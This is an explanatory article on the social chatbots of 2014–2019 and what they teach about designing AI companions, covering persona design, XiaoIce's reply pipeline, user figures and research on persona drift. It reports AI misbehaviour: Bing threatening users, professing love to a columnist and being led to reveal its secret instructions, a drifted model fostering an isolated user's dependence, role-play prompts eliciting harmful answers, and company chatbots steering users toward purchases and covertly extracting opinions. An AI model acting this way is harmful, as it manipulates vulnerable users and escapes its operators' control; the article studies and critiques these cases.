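# Lessons from the social chatbots of 2014–2019 for the design of AI companions and characters

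## What were the social chatbots of 2014–2019?

A social chatbot is a program designed for open-ended conversation and company rather than for completing a task. Between 2014 and 2019, Microsoft released several in China, Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia, beginning with XiaoIce in 2014. Luka, an American start-up, released Replika in 2017. People added Microsoft's bots to a messaging app much as they would add a friend, and wrote to them about films, homework, insomnia and break-ups.

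Each of Microsoft's bots had a persona, a fixed character with a name, age, manner, tastes and limits. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018), a survey from inside Microsoft, lists gender, speaking style, general attitude, level of knowledge and even accent among the settings. It says these should stay constant so that users know what to expect and come to trust the bot.

These bots came before today's large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, write their own replies and can take on many characters. At first, XiaoIce only picked its replies from existing sentences. In 2017, Microsoft added a neural network that could write new ones.

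People confided in simple programs long before 2014. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and answering from a script. ELIZA understood nothing, but Shum and colleagues write that many of its first users believed a real person was replying. In the sample conversation they reprint, the user brings up a boyfriend, then unhappiness, then a wish to get along better with a parent.

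### The bots and their makers

Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China on 29 May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by its developers, reports that users added the bot to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours. XiaoIce later ran on WeChat, QQ, Weibo and other Chinese platforms. Its persona was an 18-year-old girl who was affectionate, reliable and funny. According to *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), a feature for Microsoft's news site, the persona was originally 16, and the team raised her age once the bot took on new "jobs". In July 2020 Microsoft turned the business into a separate company (*Microsoft's creepy teenage chatbot Xiaoice is getting its own company*, The Next Web, 2020).

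Rinna followed in Japan in July 2015, on the messaging app LINE. Its persona was a high-school girl, and The Japan Times (2015) noted its emojis, love hearts and often indecipherable slang. Microsoft's *Rinna the AI social chatbot goes out and about in Japan’s countryside* (2018) described a "big city" girl with 7 million users, most of them in large urban areas. By then, Microsoft was working with local governments on smartphone games that used the character to raise interest in their regions. Rinna went to the new company together with XiaoIce.

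Microsoft released Tay, its first social chatbot for the United States, on 23 March 2016. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016) lists Twitter, Snapchat, GroupMe and Kik as Tay's platforms. Microsoft designed Tay to write like a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Some users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

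Microsoft replaced Tay with Zo in December 2016, this time launching on a single platform, Kik. Microsoft (2016) announced Zo as a bot that people could talk to as they would to a friend, built on the same technology as XiaoIce and Rinna. In a longer article that month, Microsoft promised "strong checks and balances" to keep users from exploiting it. It also reported that Zo had already talked with more than 100,000 people in the United States, over 5,000 of whom had had a conversation lasting more than an hour. Zo later reached Facebook Messenger, Skype and GroupMe, and Microsoft shut it down platform by platform during 2019.

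India and Indonesia were the last countries to get a bot, in 2017. The Indian bot, Ruuh, ran on Facebook Messenger. The Indonesian one ran on LINE and was called Rinna, like the Japanese bot. Zhou and colleagues explain that they designed different personas for different regions and platforms, so several characters ran on the same engine.

Replika grew out of a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Luka, made from the text messages of her best friend, Roman Mazurenko, after he died in a traffic accident in November 2015. The app opened to the public in November 2017. Unlike XiaoIce, which was one chatbot for all its users, Replika gave each user a private companion, which they shaped by answering its questions. Kuyda told The Daily Beast in the month of the launch that anonymous feedback from test users kept the team going, and that some of these users had given up thoughts of suicide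 after talking to their Replika. Nobody can check these anonymous messages, but they do mean that the company knew before the public launch that people in serious distress were using Replika.

The XiaoIce team measured their first version against SimSimi, a Korean chatbot from 2002 that let users teach it what to answer. Panda Ichiro, which appeared on LINE in Japan in 2014, told jokes and sold stamps (large emoji). When it had no sensible answer to a message, it told a related joke instead, which Zhou and colleagues say helped inspire the way XiaoIce changes the subject. In 2017 Amazon opened the Alexa Prize, a competition for "social bots" that could talk with real users about current events and other topics. The winner, Sounding Board from the University of Washington, let users steer the topic, adapted its replies to their likely interests, and drew on a collection of content that its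 makers updated daily. Zhou and colleagues saw a strong resemblance between Sounding Board and XiaoIce.

### Company instead of tasks

Apple released Siri in 2011, and Microsoft had a similar assistant, Cortana. Shum and colleagues distinguish social chatbots from these assistants by how long the conversation is meant to last. A task assistant works best when it completes the request and ends the exchange as fast as possible, whereas a social chatbot offers opinions and brings up new topics to keep the conversation going. In one of their examples, a user asks XiaoIce what time it is. The bot first replies with something related, gives the time only later, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

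At first, XiaoIce was poor at tasks by design. Di Li, the Microsoft manager in charge of it, told Spencer that the team had thrown out data from requests for facts and simple commands and kept data that would help build an attractive personality. Some users disliked the result, but many others stayed and began to treat the bot as a social being, which Li called a goal of the project.

XiaoIce gained skills later and had more than 230 by 2018, from weather reports and song requests to control of household devices. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such skills shorten conversations, because users leave once they get what they came for. They added them anyway because they expected a useful companion to win more trust and so strengthen the emotional bond in the long run. Since the skills were meant to serve the relationship, having many of them does not make XiaoIce a task assistant like Siri.

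XiaoIce's developers said their primary goal was to build an AI companion with which users would form "long-term, emotional connections", and they tied this goal to basic human needs for affection and belonging. They wanted people to come back for months, whereas earlier chatbots, including ELIZA's descendants, had mostly tried to pass for human in a short typed exchange.

The hopes of XiaoIce's developers are clearest in the excerpts they published from one user's conversations over about two months. In the first session, he tries out the bot's functions and asks whether it is human, and it replies that he will find out by chatting more. Within two weeks, he is discussing a Japanese manga with it. After four weeks, he asks what kind of boys girls like. After seven, he talks to it almost every day, and the two tell each other to go to bed. In session 71, he tells XiaoIce that a woman has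 just turned him down. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success, saying the bot had become "his preferred choice whenever he needed someone to talk to". Because the developers selected this one user, the excerpts are better evidence of what they were aiming for than of how often they achieved it.

### How many people used them

The headline figure for XiaoIce is 660 million "active users" by July 2018. Zhou and colleagues give the growth by generation, that is, by major version of the system:

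| Launch of the generation | Countries | "Active users" |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | China | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | China | 5 million |
| August 2015 | China, Japan | 20 million |
| August 2016 | China, Japan, US | 150 million |
| August 2017 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 500 million |
| July 2018 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 660 million |

Zhou and colleagues define active users as subscribed users, whereas the term ordinarily means people who have used a service recently, often within the past month. Under their definition, someone who subscribes to a chatbot's account, sends it two messages and never returns can still count as active.

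Microsoft's other figures suggest that the difference was large. In December 2016, Microsoft said XiaoIce had "over 40 million users", but the table gives 150 million for four months earlier. Users outside China cannot account for the gap, because Japan was the only other large market at the time and Rinna had only 7 million users two years later. In 2018, Shum and colleagues wrote that XiaoIce had 100 million users. Spencer's article from November of that year gives both 660 million online users and, in a quotation from the Microsoft executive Harry Shum, 100 million "friends".

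Microsoft's figures for Japan are also inconsistent. In 2016 it claimed that Rinna had had regular conversations with 20 percent of the country's population, or about 25 million people, more than three times the 7 million it reported in 2018. The 660 million figure is best read as an upper limit. But even the lowest of the Chinese figures is larger than the population of California, a comparison Microsoft made itself, and no artificial character had reached so many people before. Replika was far smaller in those years, with about 2 million users in January 2018.

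### Companion products and assistants today

Replika is still running, and the company's current description of it is a fair definition of a whole class of services. The company calls it a "personal AI companion" for ongoing conversation and emotional support, with long-term memory and a personality that the user can adjust. The company claims more than 42 million users, and in 2026 it released a rebuilt version with voice and video calls. A companion product, in this sense, is a current service that offers an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant. The makers still present the character as an addition to human relationships, not a substitute for them, much as Zhou and colleagues wrote that XiaoIce could never replace a human companion.

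The successors to the old bots include general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, as well as companion products. The assistants exist mainly to answer questions and do work, but their makers also design how they talk, what they will discuss and how warm they are. XiaoIce started as a companion and gained tasks later, while the assistants started with tasks and many people now also use them for the kind of conversation XiaoIce was made for.

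How many people do so again depends on the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie, 2026) describes companion users as people who turn to an LLM for purposes ranging from amusement and sharing experiences to personal advice, company when lonely or romantic chat. Such users made up 27% of American adults on the internet in May 2026, and a third of them considered the AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Narrower questions produce much lower numbers. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support and, according to The Next Web (2026), 4% for companionship. The Pew figure is the better guide to how many people knowingly use a chatbot as a companion, because the Elon figure also includes the much larger group who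 talk to an assistant about their lives but would not call it a companion.

A problem from the early social chatbots has recurred if its cause is still present. With so many people in similar conversations, it is easy to find a recent incident that resembles one from 2016, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the cause is the same. For example, a chatbot might give its age as 18 on Monday and 25 on Friday. An early bot might do this because it was repeating sentences written by two different strangers, while a language model might do it because Monday's conversation is no longer in the text it is working from. The transcripts would look the same, but fixing one fault would not fix the other. The same cause can also persist when the conversations have little in common. A company that judges its chatbot by how long people keep talking creates the same pressure whether the replies come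 from a database or an LLM.

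## How did they produce a reply and stay in character, compared with a language model?

XiaoIce put a reply together in stages, with a separate program for each. One program rewrote the user's message, several others labelled it, a search engine collected possible answers from a database, and a ranking program scored them. A language model instead uses a single neural network to write the reply a word at a time. XiaoIce's developers stored its persona as a list of facts, whereas a language model infers which character to play partly from the conversation.

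### One message through XiaoIce

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the 2018 version of XiaoIce with a conversation in which a user is nervous about his company's singing competition. XiaoIce tells him that its idol, Ashin of the band Mayday, is a lead singer too. The user shows little interest and says he is going to bed, and XiaoIce answers that it will see its idol in its dreams. He replies, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

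First, a program rewrites the message so that it makes sense without the rest of the conversation. This message already names Ashin, so it needs no change. In the next turn, the user writes that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", and the program replaces the pronoun with "Ashin". When he later accepts the offer of a song with just "Okay", the program expands this to "Okay, send The Time Machine". The later stages search a database, where "Okay" alone would match almost anything. The program takes the missing names from a working memory of messages, names and labels. This memory starts empty in every new session, but a separate profile of the user carries over.

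Next, a group of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) label the message. They decide whether the user is staying on the topic, which of 11 intents the message expresses, which of five emotions he shows and whether his opinion is positive, negative or neutral. Together with his profile, these labels form the "query empathy vector", which describes the user. The system then fills in a second list, the "response empathy vector", to describe the reply XiaoIce ought to give, before any of its wording exists. For the message about Ashin, the two lists look like this:

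| | The user | The reply XiaoIce should give |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | music, Ashin | music, Ashin |
| Intent | request | inform |
| Sentiment | sad and nervous, then neutral | happy |
| Opinion | neutral | positive |
| Age | 25 | 18 |
| Gender | male | female |
| Interests | singing, music | music, games, films, singing |
| Occupation | salesman | AI chatbot |
| Personality | quiet, serious | reliable, sympathetic, affectionate |

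XiaoIce uses simple rules to derive the first four entries for the reply from those for the user. The other five come from its stored profile and are the same for every user and message.

A dialogue manager now selects which part of the system will answer. A photograph goes to a program that comments on images, a question about the weather to the weather skill, and a message with an extremely negative mood to a comforting skill. Ordinary text goes to Core Chat, which handles open conversation. Within Core Chat, a topic manager can change the subject if XiaoIce's replies add nothing new or if the user is only giving answers like "OK" and "go on". In this conversation, XiaoIce had already switched from general chat to a version of Core Chat with its own music database.

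Core Chat collects candidate replies from three sources. The largest is a database of messages paired with the replies they received, which Microsoft gathered from social networks, forums and news comments, and later from XiaoIce's own conversations. The system looks for stored messages that resemble the user's and takes up to 400 of the replies paired with them. These retrieved replies tend to be good on popular topics, but the database lacks replies on subjects people rarely discuss online.

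For such subjects Microsoft added a sequence-to-sequence model, an early kind of neural network that converts the user's message into numbers and then writes a reply word by word. It learned from the same database but could answer messages that nobody in it had ever sent. To make the network answer as XiaoIce, the developers merged the two empathy vectors into one:

v = σ(W_Q e_Q + W_R e_R)

e_Q is the user's column of the table and e_R is the column for the reply, both in numerical form. W_Q and W_R are grids of weights, learned in training, that set how much each entry counts. The formula adds the two weighted columns, and the sigmoid function, σ, converts each number in the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result, v, represents how this character talks to this user. The network receives v again for every word it writes, so the persona affects the whole sentence. The network contributes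 up to 20 candidate replies. Zhou and colleagues show it answering the question about Ashin with "why not?"

The remaining source consists of sentences from public lectures and news quotations, which were not written as replies. A search for the user's words would mostly return sentences that repeat them, so the system first looks up related topics. For "Tell me about Beijing", it also searches for the Great Wall at Badaling and for Beijing snacks. This adds as many as 400 candidates, which are usually longer and more informative than the network's.

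A ranker then scores each candidate on how well it follows from the last message and from the conversation as a whole, and on how closely its labels match the response empathy vector. For replies from the paired database, the ranker also compares the user's message with the one that the reply originally answered. It was trained on 50,000 dialogues that people had rated by hand from 0 to 2. For a user who has failed an exam, "It depends on whom you compare against" is rated 0, "Don't worry, try it next time" is rated 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" is rated 2.

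XiaoIce picks its reply at random from all the candidates that score above a threshold, so two people who send the same message can receive different answers. The user who asked about Ashin got "Why not? You don't like him?", which stays on the topic and is positive about the singer, as the response vector required. If no candidate is good enough, XiaoIce sends a line that its editors wrote in advance, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?"

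Zhou and colleagues tested how much the neural network added to retrieval from the paired database. Three judges rated replies to several thousand dialogues on the 0-to-2 scale. Retrieval alone averaged 0.87, the network alone 0.40 and the two together 1.09. The judges gave a 0, the mark for a reply that would probably end the conversation, to 23% of the combined system's replies and 67% of the network's.

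### How the persona held, and where it slipped

The stored profile supplied half of the response empathy vector, which both the neural network and the ranker used. Microsoft's programs also used the profile to filter what went into the databases. They gave each sentence they collected the same kinds of labels as a user's message, and discarded any sentence that did not fit the persona. For example, a reply whose writer mentioned a husband and three children should never have reached a user.

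A sequence-to-sequence model without a profile gave inconsistent answers when Zhou and colleagues asked its age. It answered "16 and you?" to "How old are you?" and "18" to "What's your age?" The model had learned from the replies of people of many ages, and each answer could plausibly have come from one person or another. XiaoIce gave its age as 18 both times. When asked whether it had also been 18 the year before, it replied that it had made a wish to stay 18 forever and the wish had come true.

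The experiment behind this method used scripts from just two American comedies, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters. Telling the network who was speaking to whom improved its prediction of the scripted words by 8.4% on a standard measure, perplexity. The network also learned to address people by name. In the role of Penny, it answered "Do you love me?" with "Of course, I love you, Emily" or "Of course, I love you, Leonard", depending on who had asked. These results concern single lines, so they don't show whether a character would keep to one life story over weeks of conversation.

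XiaoIce often failed to stay in character. In a table of well-known conversational systems, Shum and colleagues list its main technical limitation as "inconsistent personality and responses in long dialogue". In session 71 of the sample conversations Microsoft published, a woman had just turned a user down, and XiaoIce replied that someone had turned it down that day too. When another user wanted to forget an ex-boyfriend and treat him as if he did not exist, XiaoIce answered "Mine is dead, too". Later in the same conversation, it said that it had no parents and would have no children. Its profile gave its occupation as AI chatbot, so a dead boyfriend was out of character. Most likely, a person had once written the sentence about their own life and the filter had missed it. The profile fixed a few facts, such as age and interests, but it could not cover everything a sentence might imply about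 its speaker.

### Where a language model gets its character

Each time the user writes, a language model receives a long text and continues it, rather than choosing from a stock of finished replies. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists what this text contained in the company's first search chatbot built on an LLM: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt". This is Microsoft's name for a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user speaks. Since the text includes the earlier messages, the model can interpret "him" as Ashin without a separate program to rewrite the sentence.

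The model's character starts to form in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The text comes from many kinds of speakers, and a model that predicts their words well can also imitate them. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to play one character by default, the helpful AI assistant, through example conversations, human ratings of its answers and written principles. A company that wants a companion instead can describe one in the system prompt, including a name, an age and a manner of speaking. The conversation also shapes the character, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues.

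Researchers can partly observe this character inside the network. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which are unrelated to XiaoIce's empathy vectors. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their interests. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it then averages the network's internal activity over each of two groups of responses and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction that corresponds to the trait. Developers can track activity along this direction to see whether the trait is getting stronger, or push the activity the other way to weaken it. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to detect unwanted changes of character after additional training.

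*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from Anthropic, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. The researchers had three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to jester and ghost. Each role was tested with five system prompts and 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers. For each role, they averaged the network's activity over the answers in which the model had taken on the role. In all three models, the largest difference between roles ran from fantastical characters, such as the bard, to sober professionals. The default assistant was close to the professional end. The researchers defined the "assistant axis" as the average activity for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles.

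The axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues pushed two models that had only been pretrained towards its assistant end and had them finish sentences such as "My job is to". The models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently builds the assistant out of human types that the model learned in pretraining. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related argument in 2025 that developers never fully define the assistant, so the model has to fill in a sketchy fictional character from whatever it has learned. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) takes up this argument.

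### How the character drifts

The best-known early failure came in February 2023, when Microsoft opened the new Bing to testers. Microsoft's system prompt instructed the model to identify itself as Bing and keep the chat mode's internal code name, Sydney, secret, but within days users got it to reveal both the name and the instructions. It answered some questions about its rules with threats. In a two-hour conversation, it told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his spouse. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the conversation disturbed him so much that he could not sleep afterwards.

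Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, said the trouble arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. It explained that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Microsoft first limited conversations to five turns. It soon allowed six, along with a choice between more precise and more creative answers, and later allowed 30. The cap kept most users from reaching the problem but did not make the character more stable.

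Research soon showed that other models had the same problem as Bing. In 2024 Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, talk to each other, and found that they strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. As *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises their explanation, the system prompt makes up less and less of the text as the conversation grows, so the model gives it less weight.

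Lu and colleagues found that the subject of the conversation matters as well as its length. They had AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind for up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or demanded that the model describe its own experience moved it away from the assistant end. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it there.

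The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. So the character depends more on what the user has just said than on how far it had already strayed, and a practical question can bring the assistant back. But in a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply, so both can drift further with each turn. In one example, a simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and increasingly withdrew from other people. Qwen eventually promised "I will be with you forever" and never suggested talking to anyone else.

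On average, models were more likely to answer a harmful question the further they had moved from the assistant end (correlation between 0.39 and 0.52). But leaving the assistant character does not always do harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives many more harmful answers. Users can also push a model away from the assistant character on purpose. When prompts told models to play someone who would willingly help with harmful requests, they gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the role.

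As a remedy, Lu and colleagues tried "activation capping", which keeps the network's activity from falling below a set level on the assistant axis. If h is the activity in one layer of the network, a the axis and τ the minimum level, the rule is

h ← h − a · min(⟨h, a⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, a⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up to τ; otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the isolated user, the capped Qwen remained supportive but suggested contact with other people. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time,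 and AI models played nearly all the users, so the experiment is better evidence of how drift works than of how often it happens in current products.

Companion products usually give their models a persona, which can fade during a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost their characters' knowledge and style of speech, and their answers to a personality test came to resemble the answers they gave without a character. The loss was greater when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character about itself. As the characters faded, the models also refused more of the harmful requests they had at first been willing to answer.

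Lu and colleagues saw models leave the assistant character, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw them return to it, but the two studies used different kinds of conversation. Practical requests pull a model towards the assistant character, whichever character it started with, while users' confessions and questions about the model's inner life push it away. Neither study covers the typical case of a companion product, in which a model with an assigned persona talks for weeks with someone who confides in it.

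Drift persists in some of the newest models, though not in all. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied long sessions of people using AI to write software. They copied one session at various points, asked 23 models unrelated questions after the copied text, and compared the answers with those the same models gave after meaningless text of equal length. On a 0-to-3 scale of how closely the answers kept to the usual assistant manner, 17 models lost at least 0.3 points. Most of the change appeared early in the session and did not build up. The change was also mild. For example, a model that would normally answer that it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. The models still identified themselves correctly as AI.

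When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, the average drift was small, and the five AI judges that scored the answers disagreed even on its direction. The amount of drift depends heavily on the model. Among the newer models they added in September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly at all, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by an amount in between. Inserting one short reminder that the model was an AI assistant brought nearly all the models they tested back to their usual manner.

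### Old limits and a new risk

A language model writes every reply itself, with its earlier replies as input, so it avoids the contradictions that came from borrowing other people's sentences. Canned replies are also no longer technically necessary. XiaoIce needed them when its search found nothing, but a language model can always write something that fits the message.

Memory within a conversation has improved just as much. XiaoIce's working memory held one session. The models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested could take in 131,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and none of the 100-round dialogues exceeded those limits. What carries over between conversations still depends on what the companion's maker stores. But better memory does not keep a model in character. The character faded during those dialogues even though its description stayed in the model's input throughout.

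Users can now talk a character into becoming a different one. XiaoIce might send a sentence that did not suit its persona, but it based the next reply on the same stored profile, so the slip had no lasting effect on the persona. A language model has no such record outside the conversation. If it has just promised a lonely user that it will be there forever, that promise is part of the text it uses to generate its next reply. Activation capping comes closest to restoring a fixed reference for the character, but it keeps the model near the assistant persona, and a companion may be designed to differ from that persona.

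Companion products invite conversations about the user's troubles and the AI's inner life, and Lu and colleagues' models drifted furthest out of character in those conversations. A developer who tests a new character only with short chats or practical requests will see it at its most stable.

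## Who chose the characters, and why were so many of them young women?

Microsoft's developers chose the characters themselves and gave a different reason each time. They based XiaoIce on an analysis of which users behaved well. The Rinna team thought that schoolgirls were easy to talk to and that people would forgive a schoolgirl's odd answers. Microsoft wanted Tay to sound like the young Americans the company hoped to attract. The developers did not base any of these choices on evidence about what kind of companion would do users the most good.

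### Polite users and an 18-year-old girl

To choose XiaoIce's persona for WeChat, Zhou and colleagues collected human conversations from millions of users and labelled each user as "desired" or not, depending on whether their conversations contained inappropriate requests, swearing or bullying. Most of the desired users were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl. Shum and colleagues, writing slightly earlier, give her age as 19.

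This argument is weak because Microsoft needed to know whom people would benefit from talking to, and the labels only show who talks politely. A polite student might prefer to confide in someone older, and a rude one might behave better with a character who reminded him of his grandfather.

Even the finding itself may mean very little. Suppose 60% of all users were young women, and nine in ten users were polite whatever their age or sex. Young women would then make up 60% of the polite users without being any more polite than the rest. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many of the users they labelled were young women, so their result could just reflect the number of young women in that group.

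The developers don't describe any trial in which Microsoft gave the same engine several personas, assigned users to them at random, and compared how the users felt and behaved after a few months. Such a trial could have helped show which character served people best.

The analysis makes more sense as a guide to which character the available sentences could support, although Zhou and colleagues do not present it that way. XiaoIce reused sentences people had written for most of its replies, so if young women had written most of the clean ones, a young woman was the character with the most usable lines. That would have limited the choice of character in 2014, though language models no longer have this constraint.

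The choice also affected what kind of company XiaoIce offered. In published excerpts from one man's conversations, he asks whether it has ever been in love, and it calls him by a pet name and says this is its little secret. When he remarks that it always replies quickly, it answers, "For you, I'd like to do everything." These exchanges read as flirtation as much as companionship. A companion does not have to flirt, and the developers might have noticed the flirting if they had chosen a different character.

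### A schoolgirl on LINE

Kazuna Tsuboi, a program manager at Microsoft Japan, explained how the team chose Rinna's character in an interview published by the record company Avex. The team looked for personalities that people find easy to talk to. It settled on high-school girls of around 16 because they had a "unique and interesting culture" in Japan, and the developers wanted to draw on its energy.

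Ken Sano, a business development manager at Microsoft, gave The Japan Times a more technical reason. Rinna sometimes ignored a question and said something completely unrelated. "But because it's a high school girl, you forgive it," Sano said, adding that this made the conversation more interesting. ELIZA's persona had worked in a similar way, since a psychotherapist can answer almost anything with another question. Designers who use language models seldom need a persona to excuse replies like these.

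The Japan Times (2015) reported that within a week of Rinna's launch on 31 July 2015, more than 280,000 people had added it as a friend, and some young men were calling it their girlfriend. One user wrote, "With this, I'm not lonely any more." A 19-year-old said he could understand such feelings because there were few chances to chat with girls on LINE, but to him Rinna felt like a friend. When the newspaper asked Rinna whether Microsoft was behind it, the bot replied with a picture of the Eiffel Tower and a love heart. Microsoft would not yet confirm its involvement, although its logo was on the setup page.

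Rinna appealed to more than just young men, according to figures its developers published in Japanese. *りんな* ("Rinna"; Wu, Ito and colleagues, 2016) reports that the chatbot had 2.1 million friends by the end of 2015. LINE gave the developers no information about who these people were, so they used machine learning to infer users' sex from the conversations, and estimated that about 60% were men and 40% women. "How old are you?" was the fifth most common question.

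One of Rinna's most popular features gave advice about love. It asked users questions about the person they liked, such as whether that person laughed at everything the user said. A program classified each answer as a yes or a no, and Rinna then estimated how much the other person liked the user. Around Christmas 2015, people used this feature hundreds of thousands of times a day. When the team checked 200 answers by hand, the program had classified 89% correctly, but this check didn't measure the quality of the romantic advice.

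Microsoft also turned Rinna into a celebrity. Rinna performed as a rapper in 2016 and, by Shum and colleagues' count, appeared on 11 programmes across nine television and radio stations. The best known was *Yo nimo Kimyō na Monogatari* ("Tales of the Unusual"), a long-running Fuji TV series of strange stories. Rinna appeared alongside four young actresses in the episode "Friends Forever" on 8 October 2016 (Sherman, 2016, *Microsoft Japan's AI Girl Rinna Appears in Live-Action TV Special*).

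On the Monday before the broadcast, Fuji TV launched a blog in which Rinna described its "actress debut". The first posts were about how much it was enjoying the filming. Further down, Rinna complained that nobody had helped when it made a mistake or noticed how sad it was: "Not you, who're reading this right now." The last post, on Wednesday, said that it hated everyone and wanted to disappear. In *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed*, Brown treated this as another in a series of failed Microsoft chatbots.

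Rinna's depressed blog posts were almost certainly scripted, so they are not evidence that a chatbot became depressed or broke down. Chiel, in *Microsoft's Japanese schoolgirl AI has fallen into a deep, creepy depression*, suspected that a person had written them to advertise the programme, and pointed out that Rinna was still chatting happily on Twitter. The blog came from the broadcaster and turned into a horror page as the reader scrolled down, which suits a series of eerie stories.

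As advertising, though, it took advantage of people's feelings about Rinna. When an actress plays a desperate girl, her friends know that she is acting, but Rinna played itself, under the name in people's friend lists, and reproached those friends for not noticing its distress. Some of them had said they were lonely. A company that presents a character as a friend should not use the character's suffering to get attention, even for a work of fiction.

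In March 2019 Microsoft had Rinna "graduate" from high school, and a few days later Avex signed the character to a recording contract. Its first single for the label was a cover of a song by the rock band Bacho. By May, Rinna had 7.8 million users, but Microsoft had never shown the character's face. The profile picture showed a girl in school uniform from behind, and Tsuboi thought a 3D model or a cute illustration would spoil the illusion.

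Tay was closer in age to its intended users, since Microsoft gave it a 19-year-old persona and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. The staff who wrote its material included improvisational comedians. They could give Tay a voice, but they could vouch only for the lines they wrote, and Tay also learned from strangers. In the week Tay failed, SoraNews24 (2016) compared it with Rinna, which was complaining about hay fever and talking about anime. The two personas were similar enough that a teenage girl's manner cannot explain why Tay became notorious. Chiel mentions that Rinna had also chatted about Hitler.

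### Coupons from a friend

Microsoft saw Rinna as a sales tool from the first weeks. Sano told The Japan Times that LINE users were tired of companies that only sent them promotions, and that brands wanted accounts people would enjoy talking to. Paying staff to chat with users was too expensive, but a chatbot could do it.

In an example from Shum and colleagues, a user tells Rinna that they are hungry. Rinna suggests a sweet snack, says it loves a particular brand of crisp biscuits, and describes the coconut flavour. Once the user is curious, Rinna asks them to say "Coupon, please", and they receive a grocery store's coupon. Shum and colleagues write that Rinna waited until the user's intention was clear. They report a "much higher conversion rate" than coupon markets or advertising campaigns, meaning a larger share of people went on to buy, but they give no figures.

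Even if the rate was higher, part of the difference may have come from who received Rinna's coupons. Someone who has just said they are hungry and then asks for a coupon is already more likely to use it than someone who receives one in a mass mailing. The example also gives a different impression from the paper's description, because Rinna was creating the user's wish as much as detecting it. The user mentioned hunger, but Rinna introduced the biscuits, claimed to love a food it could not eat and told the user what to ask for.

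In September 2016 the Japanese convenience-store chain Lawson put Rinna's engine into its own character, Akiko, a 20-year-old student with an evening job in one of its shops. *企業アバターの効果* ("The effects of corporate avatars") by Nishikawa and Shirai (西川 and 白井, 2017) describes how Akiko was created. Shirai was the Lawson manager in charge of the character. Three employees had invented Akiko in 2010, and the team modelled her on a young woman Shirai remembered from a shop in Osaka, whose smile had brought customers in. They also expected a character to attract less public anger than a company logo.

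Lawson could not let Akiko be as cheeky as Rinna, because Akiko represented the company. For two weeks, Lawson's staff spent about four hours a day checking test versions for unsuitable replies. The finished bot would chat about anything and occasionally offered a coupon for sweets. Its horoscopes ended with a product recommendation, and in a word game it answered only with the names of Lawson's goods and services.

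Akiko also collected information. According to Nishikawa and Shirai, it once gathered nearly 700,000 survey answers in a day. In a campaign for a brand of green tea, it asked users whether they had ever drunk it and gave a free coupon only to those who had not. Lawson called its records of users' conversations with Akiko "friend data" and valued them because people told Akiko things they would normally tell only a friend. Staff could have Akiko mention a product in conversation to find out what someone thought of it without asking.

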